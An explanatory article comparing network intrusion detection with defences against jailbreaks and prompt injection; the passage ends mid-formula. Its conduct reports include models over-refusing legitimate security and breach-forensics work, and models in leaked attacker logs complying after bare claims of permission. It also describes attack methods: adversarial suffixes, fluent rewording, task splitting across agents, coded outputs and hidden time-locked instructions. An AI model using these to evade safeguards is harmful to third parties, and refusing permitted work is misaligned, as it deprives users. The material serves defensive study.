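# How defending AI systems against jailbreaks differs from defending networks

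## How network defenders detect attacks, and what a jailbreak is

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and office assistants on these models and add safeguards, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and obtains behaviour they are meant to prevent, such as detailed help with building a weapon.

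People who defend against jailbreaks took much of their vocabulary from network security, the older field of keeping intruders out of an organisation's computers. A blue team defends a system, and a red team attacks it with permission, to test it. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one failure does not leave the system undefended. The basic tool of network defence is a rule that recognises a known attack. Defenders can often write such rules for network attacks, but the rules work less well against jailbreaks, because an attacker can endlessly reword ordinary language. Defenders of language models therefore rely mostly on probability estimates, monitoring and human review.

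### One intrusion, from the flaw to the shared indicators

In 2025 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published an account of a break-in at a large, unnamed federal agency. The break-in is a good example of the classical routine, partly because the routine failed in several places. The agency ran GeoServer, a program that serves map data, on machines open to the internet. On 30 June 2024 a critical flaw in GeoServer became public that let anyone run code on an affected server without logging in. Intruders used it against the agency on 11 July.

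The first defence against such a connection is usually a firewall. A firewall is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary software enforces a rule and no model's judgement affects the result. The rule specifies which addresses, ports and protocols may connect. But a public map server must accept web requests from strangers, so its firewall can work as intended and still let a malicious request through.

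Behind the firewall, an intrusion detection system examines what the traffic contains. Its simplest method is to compare activity with a list of signatures. A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a byte string or a file hash, that identifies a known attack. The standard US government manual is still Scarfone and Mell (2007), *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*; a draft revision of 2012 never became final. One of its examples is an email attachment named "freepics.exe", a name characteristic of one known piece of malware. Suricata's *Rules Format*, the documentation of a widely used open-source detection program, explains how to write such patterns down. In that format, a rule that looks for the same file name in web requests could read:

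```
alert http $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (msg:"Request for freepics.exe"; flow:established,to_server; http.uri; content:"freepics.exe"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

The first word is the action the program takes on a match. Here it raises an alert; with `drop` instead, it would also discard the packet. `http` limits the rule to web traffic, and the part with the arrow limits it to traffic from any port on the organisation's own machines to any port on an outside machine. Inside the parentheses, `flow` narrows the match to requests travelling to a server over an open connection. `http.uri` and `content` together specify the signature, the twelve characters that must appear in the requested web address. The remaining fields are labels. `msg` holds the text an analyst will read, and `sid` and `rev` give the rule's number and version.

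An analyst can see at once why this rule fired, which is a large part of its appeal. But Scarfone and Mell point out that an attacker can evade it by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". They judge signatures very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against unknown threats and many variants of known ones. MITRE's *Network Traffic Signature Analysis* notes that encryption causes further misses, because the pattern may be in a part of the traffic that the detector cannot read.

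The federal agency's endpoint detection tool, software that watches individual machines instead of the network between them, detected the attack early. On 15 July it found a publicly available traffic-relaying program on the first map server and raised an alert, which nobody at the agency noticed.

A person needs to review alerts because most of them are ambiguous. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes an event, which is any observable occurrence on a computer system, from an incident, which actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or breaks the rules that protect them. Deciding whether an event is an incident often takes further analysis. In a large organisation, this is done by the security operations centre, the team that monitors alerts and responds to them, often by following written procedures.

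Nobody had read the first alert when the intruders entered a second map server through the same flaw on 24 July. They also reached a database server and a web server, which had no endpoint protection. On 31 July the endpoint tool flagged a file on the database server as suspected malware. This time the security operations centre contained the server, opened an investigation and asked CISA for help. The breached agency had not tested its response plan for a long time, and the plan had no procedure for giving outsiders access to its security tools. This slowed CISA's investigators, who could not at first review all the logs.

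Containment limits the damage, and a patch removes the cause. Once an administrator installs the corrected version of GeoServer, every attack that depends on that flaw fails, however the attacker disguises it. The agency had not done so by 24 July. (It was still inside the official deadline, since CISA had added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities only nine days before.)

The last step is to share the evidence with other organisations. CISA published two internet addresses that the intruders had used and the hashes of seven files (a hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Such traces are called indicators of compromise, which *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) defines as observable artefacts of an attacker or of the attacker's activities. Other organisations can load them into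 their own tools within minutes, block new connections and search old logs for break-ins they missed, so one team's investigation can protect thousands of organisations.

Paine and colleagues arrange indicators in a "Pyramid of Pain", ordered by how much trouble an attacker has in changing them. File hashes are at the bottom, because recompiling a program or making a trivial change to it gives it a new hash. Above them come internet addresses, domain names, the traces that malware leaves on networks and machines, the attacker's tools and, at the top, the attacker's whole way of working. Indicators near the top last longer, but they are less precise and take far more effort to find. Fragile indicators are still useful, because attackers do not always bother to change them. For example, British officials and industry partners circulated nine hashes and email subject lines, five internet addresses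 and seven domain names for defending against APT33, a group that the security industry considers state-sponsored. Indicators only work if a defender can extract the trace and recognise it when it turns up again, which is seldom possible with reworded prose.

### Statistical detection and its errors

Besides matching signatures, network defenders use anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour. Dorothy Denning described this approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which assumes that someone who exploits a system will use it abnormally. Her model uses a computer's audit records to build a statistical profile of how each user normally behaves (when they log in, which programs they run, how much of the machine they use) and reports departures from that profile. In an example from Scarfone and Mell, web traffic normally takes up 13 per cent of a network's bandwidth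 during working hours, and the system alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that.

The method can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, which a list of signatures cannot reliably do, but it also flags a lot of innocent behaviour. For example, it may flag a large monthly file transfer for maintenance as possible theft if the system built its profile in a week without one. An intruder can also increase malicious activity so slowly that a self-adjusting profile comes to count it as normal. Analysts often struggle to work out why an alert fired.

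Spam filters are statistical too. The email announcing the document by Paine and colleagues, RFC Editor's *RFC 9424 on Indicators of Compromise (IoCs)* (2023), shows a filter's scores in its header. The message scored 0.533, and the filter would have marked it as spam at 5. Three checks on the sending server added about 2.2 points in total. A Bayesian test, which uses the words in earlier mail to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam, subtracted 1.9. Modern endpoint tools likewise combine lists of hashes with trained models that score files and behaviour. Paine and colleagues class machine learning among the "more subjective controls" because someone has to check by hand whether the events it picks out are malicious.

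The software that does this scoring for a language model is a classifier: a model that scores an input, an output or a whole exchange for how likely it is to be harmful. The threshold is the score at which it blocks or raises an alert. Suppose that a classifier gives scores between 0 and 1, and that its developers test it on 1,000 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones. With invented counts, the results at two thresholds might be:

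| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 200 | 9,800 | 95% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 800 | 200 | 10 | 9,990 | 80% | 0.1% |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier correctly flags (950 out of 1,000 in the first row). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags (200 out of 10,000). Raising the threshold to 0.9 wrongly flags 190 fewer harmless cases but misses 150 more harmful ones. The classifier itself is the same in both rows, and its operators choose which mistakes to accept by setting the threshold. Scarfone and Mell describe the same trade-off in intrusion detection and observe that many organisations accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. False alarms are a bigger problem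 in practice than the table suggests, because harmful cases make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of this test set. False alarms can then outnumber true ones even at a low false positive rate.

Both figures differ from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that obtain the harmful result. An attack that the classifier misses may still fail because the model refuses or gives a useless answer.

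*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, examines why machine learning had done well in many fields but rather poorly at detecting network intruders. Part of the explanation is that learning algorithms are better at recognising more of what they have already seen than at picking out something new, as anomaly detection requires. Errors also do more harm than in most other applications. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can compromise an organisation's network. Normal traffic varies so much that it is hard to define. Even a correct detection leaves what Sommer and Paxson called a semantic gap, because an analyst who knows that activity is unusual must still work out whether it is an attack. Researchers also had few realistic public datasets for testing detectors, and attackers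 adapt to whatever defenders deploy.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim machine learning at narrow, well-understood threats rather than abandon it. The consequences of errors and attackers who adapt remain serious problems for classifiers that guard language models. The shortage of examples is less serious, because a language model can write large amounts of labelled training text.

### One request through an application built on a language model

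A recruiting assistant will serve as the example. A recruiter wants to know which of forty applicants to interview, and the request passes through these stages:

1. Before any conversation starts, the developer has written a system prompt, the standing instructions for the model ("help recruiters compare applicants against the job description"). The developer can state limits here, but they are only more text for the model to process.
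2. The recruiter types the question, which is the user input. A classifier can score it before the model runs, and ordinary software can check who is asking.
3. The application fetches the CVs. These are the retrieved documents, and the application joins them to the system prompt and the question in one long text. A classifier can scan them first.
4. The model generates a continuation of that text. Its training is a safeguard in its own right, because developers train models to refuse certain requests.
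5. The continuation may include a call to a tool, a piece of ordinary software that can, say, search a database or send an email. Deterministic controls fit well at this point. If the email software sends no invitation until a person approves it, that holds whatever the model generates.
6. The recruiter receives the output. A classifier can score it on the way, either as the model produces it or once it is complete, and the application can withhold it.

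As another safeguard, the application keeps telemetry, the records of its activity that defenders use to detect and investigate attacks. By looking across many requests, staff can find an account that has tried fifty versions of the same forbidden question, even though each attempt might have looked harmless on its own.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The third stage, where the application joins everything into one text, exposes the model to prompt injection. In this attack, the model reads material, such as an email or a CV, that contains hidden instructions and follows them against its user's interest. The Record, a security news site, relays an example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which an applicant hides text in a CV and the recruiting tool follows it as a command to approve the applicant.

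The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in a database. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Current language models, however, "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt", according to NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). In ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency explains that a model only ever processes a next token, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The agency advises them to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone else can trick into misusing its user's authority.

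Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to people using it interchangeably with "jailbreak", as many do (Willison, 2024). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model itself (reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). "Jailbreak" now also covers getting past classifiers and other safeguards around the model.

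Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in who attacks whom. In a typical jailbreak, the user is the attacker and might use the model's help to harm third parties. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the email or CV that contains the hidden instructions. An attack can be both, for instance when the hidden instructions are themselves a jailbreak.

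The difference between prompt injection and a jailbreak matters for defence because much of the damage from prompt injection is done through tools. A developer who cannot stop the model from following a hidden instruction can still deny it permission to send invitations or delete files. Permissions also help against a jailbreak when the attacker wants the model to act. But when the attacker wants information, the answer itself is the harmful result. The defender then has to judge the text, because the only way to block it by withdrawing permission would be to refuse the user any answer.

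## Why filters that match known text fail against jailbreaks

Filters that block a prompt because of its wording are the closest equivalent in a language-model application to signatures in network defense. Some look for listed phrases, and others look for text so improbable that a person is unlikely to have written it. Both kinds can stop attacks that look the way the defender expects, but they miss most others for three reasons. First, the harm in a request lies in its meaning, which can be worded in many ways. Second, the same request can be legitimate or not depending on who makes it. Third, an attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

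### Phrase lists and likelihood filters

A phrase list works like the Suricata rule for "freepics.exe", except that it searches prompts. It stops people who paste in a published jailbreak unchanged, but they can evade it by changing a few words.

A likelihood filter does not need a copy of the attack because it uses the probability a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested such filters against jailbreaks in which a program adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a harmful request. The program chooses the tokens that make the model most likely to comply, and the suffix is usually gibberish.

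The filter measures how surprising the text is. The usual measure is perplexity, which *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) gives for a stretch of L tokens starting at position j:

```
PPL_j = exp( -(1/L) × sum of log P(w_i | w_1, ..., w_(i-1)) ),  for i = j to j+L-1
```

The filter calculates the perplexity of each stretch of the prompt by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, flipping the sign and taking the exponential. It blocks the prompt if any stretch is above a threshold. It checks stretches separately because a long normal prompt can hide a short strange passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with a log probability of −3 each and a 20-token suffix at −10 each. The average over the whole prompt is −3.7, a perplexity of about 40, against about 20 for the ordinary part alone. Normal prompts can easily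 differ by that much, but a 16-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 22,000.

Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter caught every suffix attack on five small open models. It also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which they considered untenable for a filter that simply discards what it flags. They were more hopeful about using the filter against attackers who adapt, because when they also optimized the suffixes for low perplexity, the attack stopped working.

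Other ways of generating prompts avoid that difficulty. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built a likelihood filter with a 16-token window and set its threshold to block 1 per cent of 805 ordinary instructions. As part of a larger experiment on combined safeguards, they tested it with 100 harmful requests in three forms: unchanged, with one known machine-made suffix, and inside fluent text that a search program had assembled from ordinary sentences. The attack success rates below are for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, over 300 attempts in each case.

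| Form of the request | Blocked by the filter | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| With the known suffix | 100 of 100 | 32% | 0% |
| In fluent text | 0 of 100 | 74% | 72% |

The filter stops the suffix attack completely but does almost nothing to stop attacks written in fluent text. It measures only how likely each word is given the words before it, and in fluent text each word is likely. Even a plainly worded request for help with a crime, as in the first row, passes the filter because it is ordinary English. Only the model's own training keeps the success rate of such requests at 7 per cent.

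Alotaibi and Ahmed got the same block counts with a second small model, Llama-2-7b-chat. Tests on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 models gave similar results for prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. A likelihood filter may still be worth running as a first check that takes little compute and flags odd prompts for closer inspection, as Jain and colleagues suggested.

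### Claims of permission in real attackers' logs

Attackers outside the laboratory often don't use elaborate prompts. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, draws on prompt logs from machines where hackers ran coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, and most of the models they used were closed commercial ones, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

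In the logs Talos examined, most of the time the user wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Some users claimed to own the target. Others called the work a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose.

One operator wanted to send test emails to tens of millions of old addresses. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had no known relationship with the sender. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former members of its own website. The model accepted this unverified claim and dropped its objection, although the emails had not changed and the names of the address lists pointed to other sources.

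A bare claim of permission did not always work. In several logs, models asked for written authorisation or a link to a bug bounty programme, and one hacker gave up on such a model and switched to an uncensored one. Talos reports no success rates, and its evidence comes from people careless enough to leave their logs exposed. The logs therefore show that a bare claim can be enough, but not how often it works or what more careful attackers do.

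A phrase list that included claims of authorisation would also match messages from authorised testers, who make the same claims truthfully. One set of logs seems to have come from a legitimate researcher, whose instructions to the model listed which systems were in and out of scope for a private bug bounty programme.

A signature is useful only if attackers produce it far more often than everyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and that 60 per cent of the malicious requests and 30 per cent of the legitimate ones mention permission. A rule that blocks any request mentioning permission would stop 60 malicious requests and 29,970 legitimate ones, about 500 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Attackers could then avoid the rule by not mentioning permission.

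Some models have refused requests more often when the user claimed to have permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student blue teams defend live systems against professional red teams. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8 per cent of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or the contest, and 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers rewrote the first group without the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models also refused 30.5 per cent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 per cent of prompts without them.

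These models counted the claim against the user, while many of the models in Talos's logs counted it in the user's favour. Either way, the models were guessing at a fact that the text did not contain. Guessing too cautiously can also do harm. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, a cloud model refused in July 2026 to analyse forensic data for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while the company was responding to a breach.

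### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Cisco Talos also saw attackers spread risky work over several sessions and files. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus took this furthest. They divided each intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents (language models that act through tools in a loop), gave no single agent the whole objective, and favoured neutral verbs in the instructions. They broke into a series of organisations, mostly in South-East Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

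Someone who knows how a piece of malicious software breaks down into ordinary functions can request each function in a separate conversation and combine them afterwards. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this a mosaic prompt in *LLM Censorship*. A filter that checks one conversation at a time misses the attack because the other parts and the plan for combining them are outside that conversation. Even a filter that judged meaning perfectly would miss it, so this is a different problem from rewording.

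The attacker must know how the parts fit together, which rules out many novices. Glukhov and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which a model has only two permitted answers and a user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. This would work in principle, given a capable enough model, but at eight bits per character, a 2,000-character page would take 16,000 separate conversations. An operator that watches for unusual accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

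When all the parts are in one conversation, a monitor can read them together. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although none achieves it alone. They had a language model play the agent and simulate its tools on 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. Monitors that scored the agent's actions for suspicion reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95 per cent of the time.

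The monitors were much worse at raising the alarm at the right moment. In one transcript, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that is still harmless, and one at message 71 would come too late. Reading the whole conversation therefore helps a lot in identifying a split task, but it may not stop the task in time, and it does not help when the attacker splits the task across several conversations that nobody connects.

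### Two arguments that filtering has limits in principle

Trained classifiers try to catch reworded jailbreaks by judging their meaning. Glukhov and colleagues call this approach semantic censorship and argue that it cannot be fully reliable either.

Their first argument concerns prompts and answers that contain programs. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs behave like malware and others don't, so no filter can correctly identify malware in every case.

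The theorem is sound, but it assumes a computer with unlimited memory and a filter that must judge every possible program correctly. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues accept. It also does not rule out a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people actually submit, or one that blocks whatever it cannot analyse. Antivirus software has always worked under the same limit.

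Their second argument is about filters that read only the model's output. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any forbidden text, some reversible code turns it into a permitted one, so a user can ask the model to answer in that code and then decode the answer. If the filter must treat a coded text like the original whenever the user can decode it, it cannot safely permit any text, since any text might be a forbidden one in code. A filter that does not know which codes the user knows must therefore permit everything or forbid everything.

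This proof holds only if a model can apply any code a user describes. That was doubtful in 2023, but it has become more plausible as models have gained tools for running programs, as Glukhov and colleagues expected. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic in which disguise still made a model's answers worse. Two jailbreaks that scatter the request and disguise the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the score less.

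The assumption that the filter sees only the output no longer holds for the best-defended systems. Anthropic's newer classifiers read the answer together with the prompt, where a user would have to explain the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result does not cover such filters, although the arguments from Rice's theorem and mosaic prompts still apply.

The proof also treats a text as forbidden if it might be a coded version of something harmful, whereas a classifier estimates how likely that is. A bread recipe could in principle be a weapon recipe in code, but it almost never is, so a filter that lets it through will rarely be wrong.

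In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use an argument from cryptography to study prompt filters that run much faster than the models they protect. In their main theorem, they prove that for some models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that the sender can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. In this version, the key comes from r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who does not know the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row, and extra computers do not help. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, with r = 2, t = 10 and n = 55 (5 × 11), ten squarings lead to 16. The sender can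 replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with 24, its remainder after division by 40 (4 × 10), and 2^24 also leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 55. The shortcut saves little computation here but an enormous amount when t is in the billions.

The attacker then hides the locked message in ordinary text. A language model normally writes by using random bits to choose among likely tokens. The attacker replaces those bits with the locked message, and because the message also looks random, the resulting text looks like any other text from that model. The model under attack recovers the bits, does the long computation, opens the message and follows the instructions inside, but the filter doesn't have enough compute to do the same computation.

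The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Time-lock puzzles exist.** This is a standard assumption in cryptography, though nobody has proved it. A large quantum computer would break the version above, but researchers have since built puzzles on a lattice problem that they expect to resist one.
- **The filter is much weaker than the model.** This is still common, because companies want filters that add little cost.
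- **The filter cannot see inside the model.** This is no longer true everywhere. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe includes probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A probe can make use of work that the large model has already done, which in principle includes opening the puzzle.
- **The model recovers and obeys the hidden message.** Ball and colleagues built a model for the proof that does this, and they call its behaviour contrived. The theorem does not establish that any model in use behaves this way.

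The paper cites a precedent to answer the objection that its result is contrived. Programmers thought a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts was only a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a fair reason to keep the result in mind, but weak evidence about ordinary models. Two other theorems cover filters with far more computing power, but they require a model that shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key the attacker can use. This describes a sabotaged model better than one whose developer is trying to protect it.

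Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that read the answer, including filters that run for longer than the model. It matters only when the harm in an answer is very hard to judge. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are usually closer to the easy case, at least if the model has not disguised them.

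Both papers argue well against promising a filter that nobody can get past. But neither gives an attack success rate or a false positive rate for any filter in use, and defenders can only learn those rates by testing.

### The comparison with polymorphic malware

Network defenders met a similar problem long before jailbreaks. Polymorphic malware changes its code from copy to copy but still does the same thing. In *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) describe how this automatic rewriting makes it hard to write simple signatures.

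Defenders kept developing signatures, however. *Polygraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, generates signatures for polymorphic worms from several separate fragments instead of one continuous string. This works because an exploit has to trigger a particular flaw in a particular program, which usually requires some of its bytes to stay the same. Other researchers looked at behaviour instead. Nemu, the detector in *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks*, runs suspicious network traffic on an emulated processor and checks for patterns typical of attack code, such as code that decrypts itself.

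In both network security and AI security, attackers evaded fixed patterns by rewriting their inputs, which pushed defenders to look at what an input does. Malware detection remained useful even though it was never perfect. But a jailbreak has no bytes that it must keep. Developers train models to understand the same request in many wordings, so a more capable model may give an attacker more wordings to choose from.

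Behaviour is also harder to interpret for jailbreaks than for network attacks. Ordinary network traffic seldom contains code that decrypts itself, so detecting such code with an emulator is strong evidence of an attack. Running a prompt through a model only produces an answer, and a person or a classifier still has to decide whether it is harmful.

Legitimate testers also use attack tools on networks, so network defenders have to work out who is allowed to do what. But Campbell and colleagues point out that authorisation in professional security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. A security team can check whether a tester has a contract and which systems it covers, while a chatbot often has only the user's word.

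## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Phrase lists and likelihood filters screen requests by wording, while classifiers trained by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screen them by subject. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Cunningham and colleagues described its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, a year later. Anthropic built both mainly to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

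### From a written list to a score

A network analyst usually writes a signature after seeing the traces of an attack. To build a Constitutional Classifier, researchers describe the content they want to block, and language models write the training examples.

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published for chemical weapons restricts any conversation about acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. It also restricts help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks. A second list permits topics such as school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking and the safe storage of household chemicals. It also permits plainly harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam or building a gun. The classifier learns to let these through, so it covers only chemical weapons and leaves other harms to the model's own training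 and other safeguards.

A language model then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. An ordinary model would refuse to write the harmful answers, so the researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to help but not to refuse. Another model removes any refusals that remain.

The next step is augmentation. Software translates the examples into other languages, paraphrases them, varies the system prompt and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, often in combination. These changes preserve the meaning, so each example keeps its label and the classifier has to learn what the different wordings have in common. The researchers also use a model to generate new attacks, and they add harmless queries collected from contractors. In their tests, classifiers generally improved with more kinds of augmentation, more training data and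 a larger underlying model, though low-quality attack examples could make them worse.

The classifiers themselves are language models that the researchers train further on this material. The first version has two. An input classifier scores the prompt. An output classifier has an extra layer that produces a number after every token of the answer, an estimate of how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. In slightly simplified notation, its training minimises

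```
loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum of BCE(y, p_t),  for t = 1 to T
BCE(y, p) = -[ y × log(p) + (1 - y) × log(1 - p) ]
```

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_t is the classifier's score after the first t of the answer's T tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes scores that are far from y. For a harmful answer, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The next-token loss continues to train the classifier on ordinary language modelling, and λ sets the weight of that loss.

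When the system is running, it compares each score with a threshold and stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores climb from 0.02 to 0.31 over three sentences, then reach 0.6 in the middle of the fourth, the user gets three and a half sentences. The system cannot reverse a decision to stop, so the researchers gradually replace each score with the highest score so far during training.

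The output classifier scores an answer token by token, so the application can show the answer while the model is still generating it, but some harmful text could get out before the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 jailbreak attempts. When they cut the answers off at the token where the classifier would have stopped them, 117 still contained harmful information.

The method is somewhat less transparent than signature matching. Anyone can read a constitution to learn what the classifier is meant to block, but a score of 0.6 on a particular answer comes with no explanation.

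### The first version and its tests

Two different systems appear in the first paper, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

Anthropic tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers in a bug bounty. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against what a model without safeguards would typically give, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as much. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval from roughly 3,200 to 7,400. The commonly quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" uses the low end of that interval.

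None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. The researchers think many of the best reports did more to exploit the grader than to get past the classifiers, for instance by obtaining very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report seemed to succeed completely, but a bug had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the answer.

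The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was unusable as a product. Stopping every attacker is much less impressive when the system also blocks so many other requests.

Replaying a sample of the participants' prompts gives a rough idea of how much each safeguard contributed. The attack success rate was about 16 per cent against a helpful-only model, 14 per cent against a model trained to refuse, 2 per cent once the researchers added the input classifier, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers. The first figure is probably low because participants had changed the questions to get past the classifiers, often so much that the answers no longer contained the information the grader checked for.

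The other system was meant to be practical. It used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, and it covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement (2025). The system needed 23.7 per cent more computation. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

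These were automated tests, and the bounty participants had never attacked this system. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over the week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

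### Reading the whole exchange, cheaply

The first version scored prompts and answers separately. Some jailbreaks exploited this by making the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier scored it as harmless. Others split a request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a long prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Red teamers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query, but the exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the pair it replaced.

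To reduce computation, the researchers built a cascade. A lightweight first stage scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more computation. The first stage's threshold can be low because a false alarm there adds only a little computation and the user never notices it.

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe. As Claude processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, z, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(-z)), so a logit of 0 means 50 per cent and a logit of −4 means about 2 per cent. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every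 layer would take about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a very high logit, and one alarm is enough to interrupt an exchange. The researchers therefore average the logits over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has +8, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 per cent. The odd token alone would give more than 99.9 per cent. In operation they use a running average, which requires storing only one number.

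They also had to deal with harmful answers that begin harmlessly. Such an answer carries the label "harmful" as a whole, so an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for correctly giving the opening paragraph a low score. The researchers weight each position t by its averaged logit, written here as m_t:

```
loss = sum of w_t × BCE(y, p_t),  where p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(-m_t))
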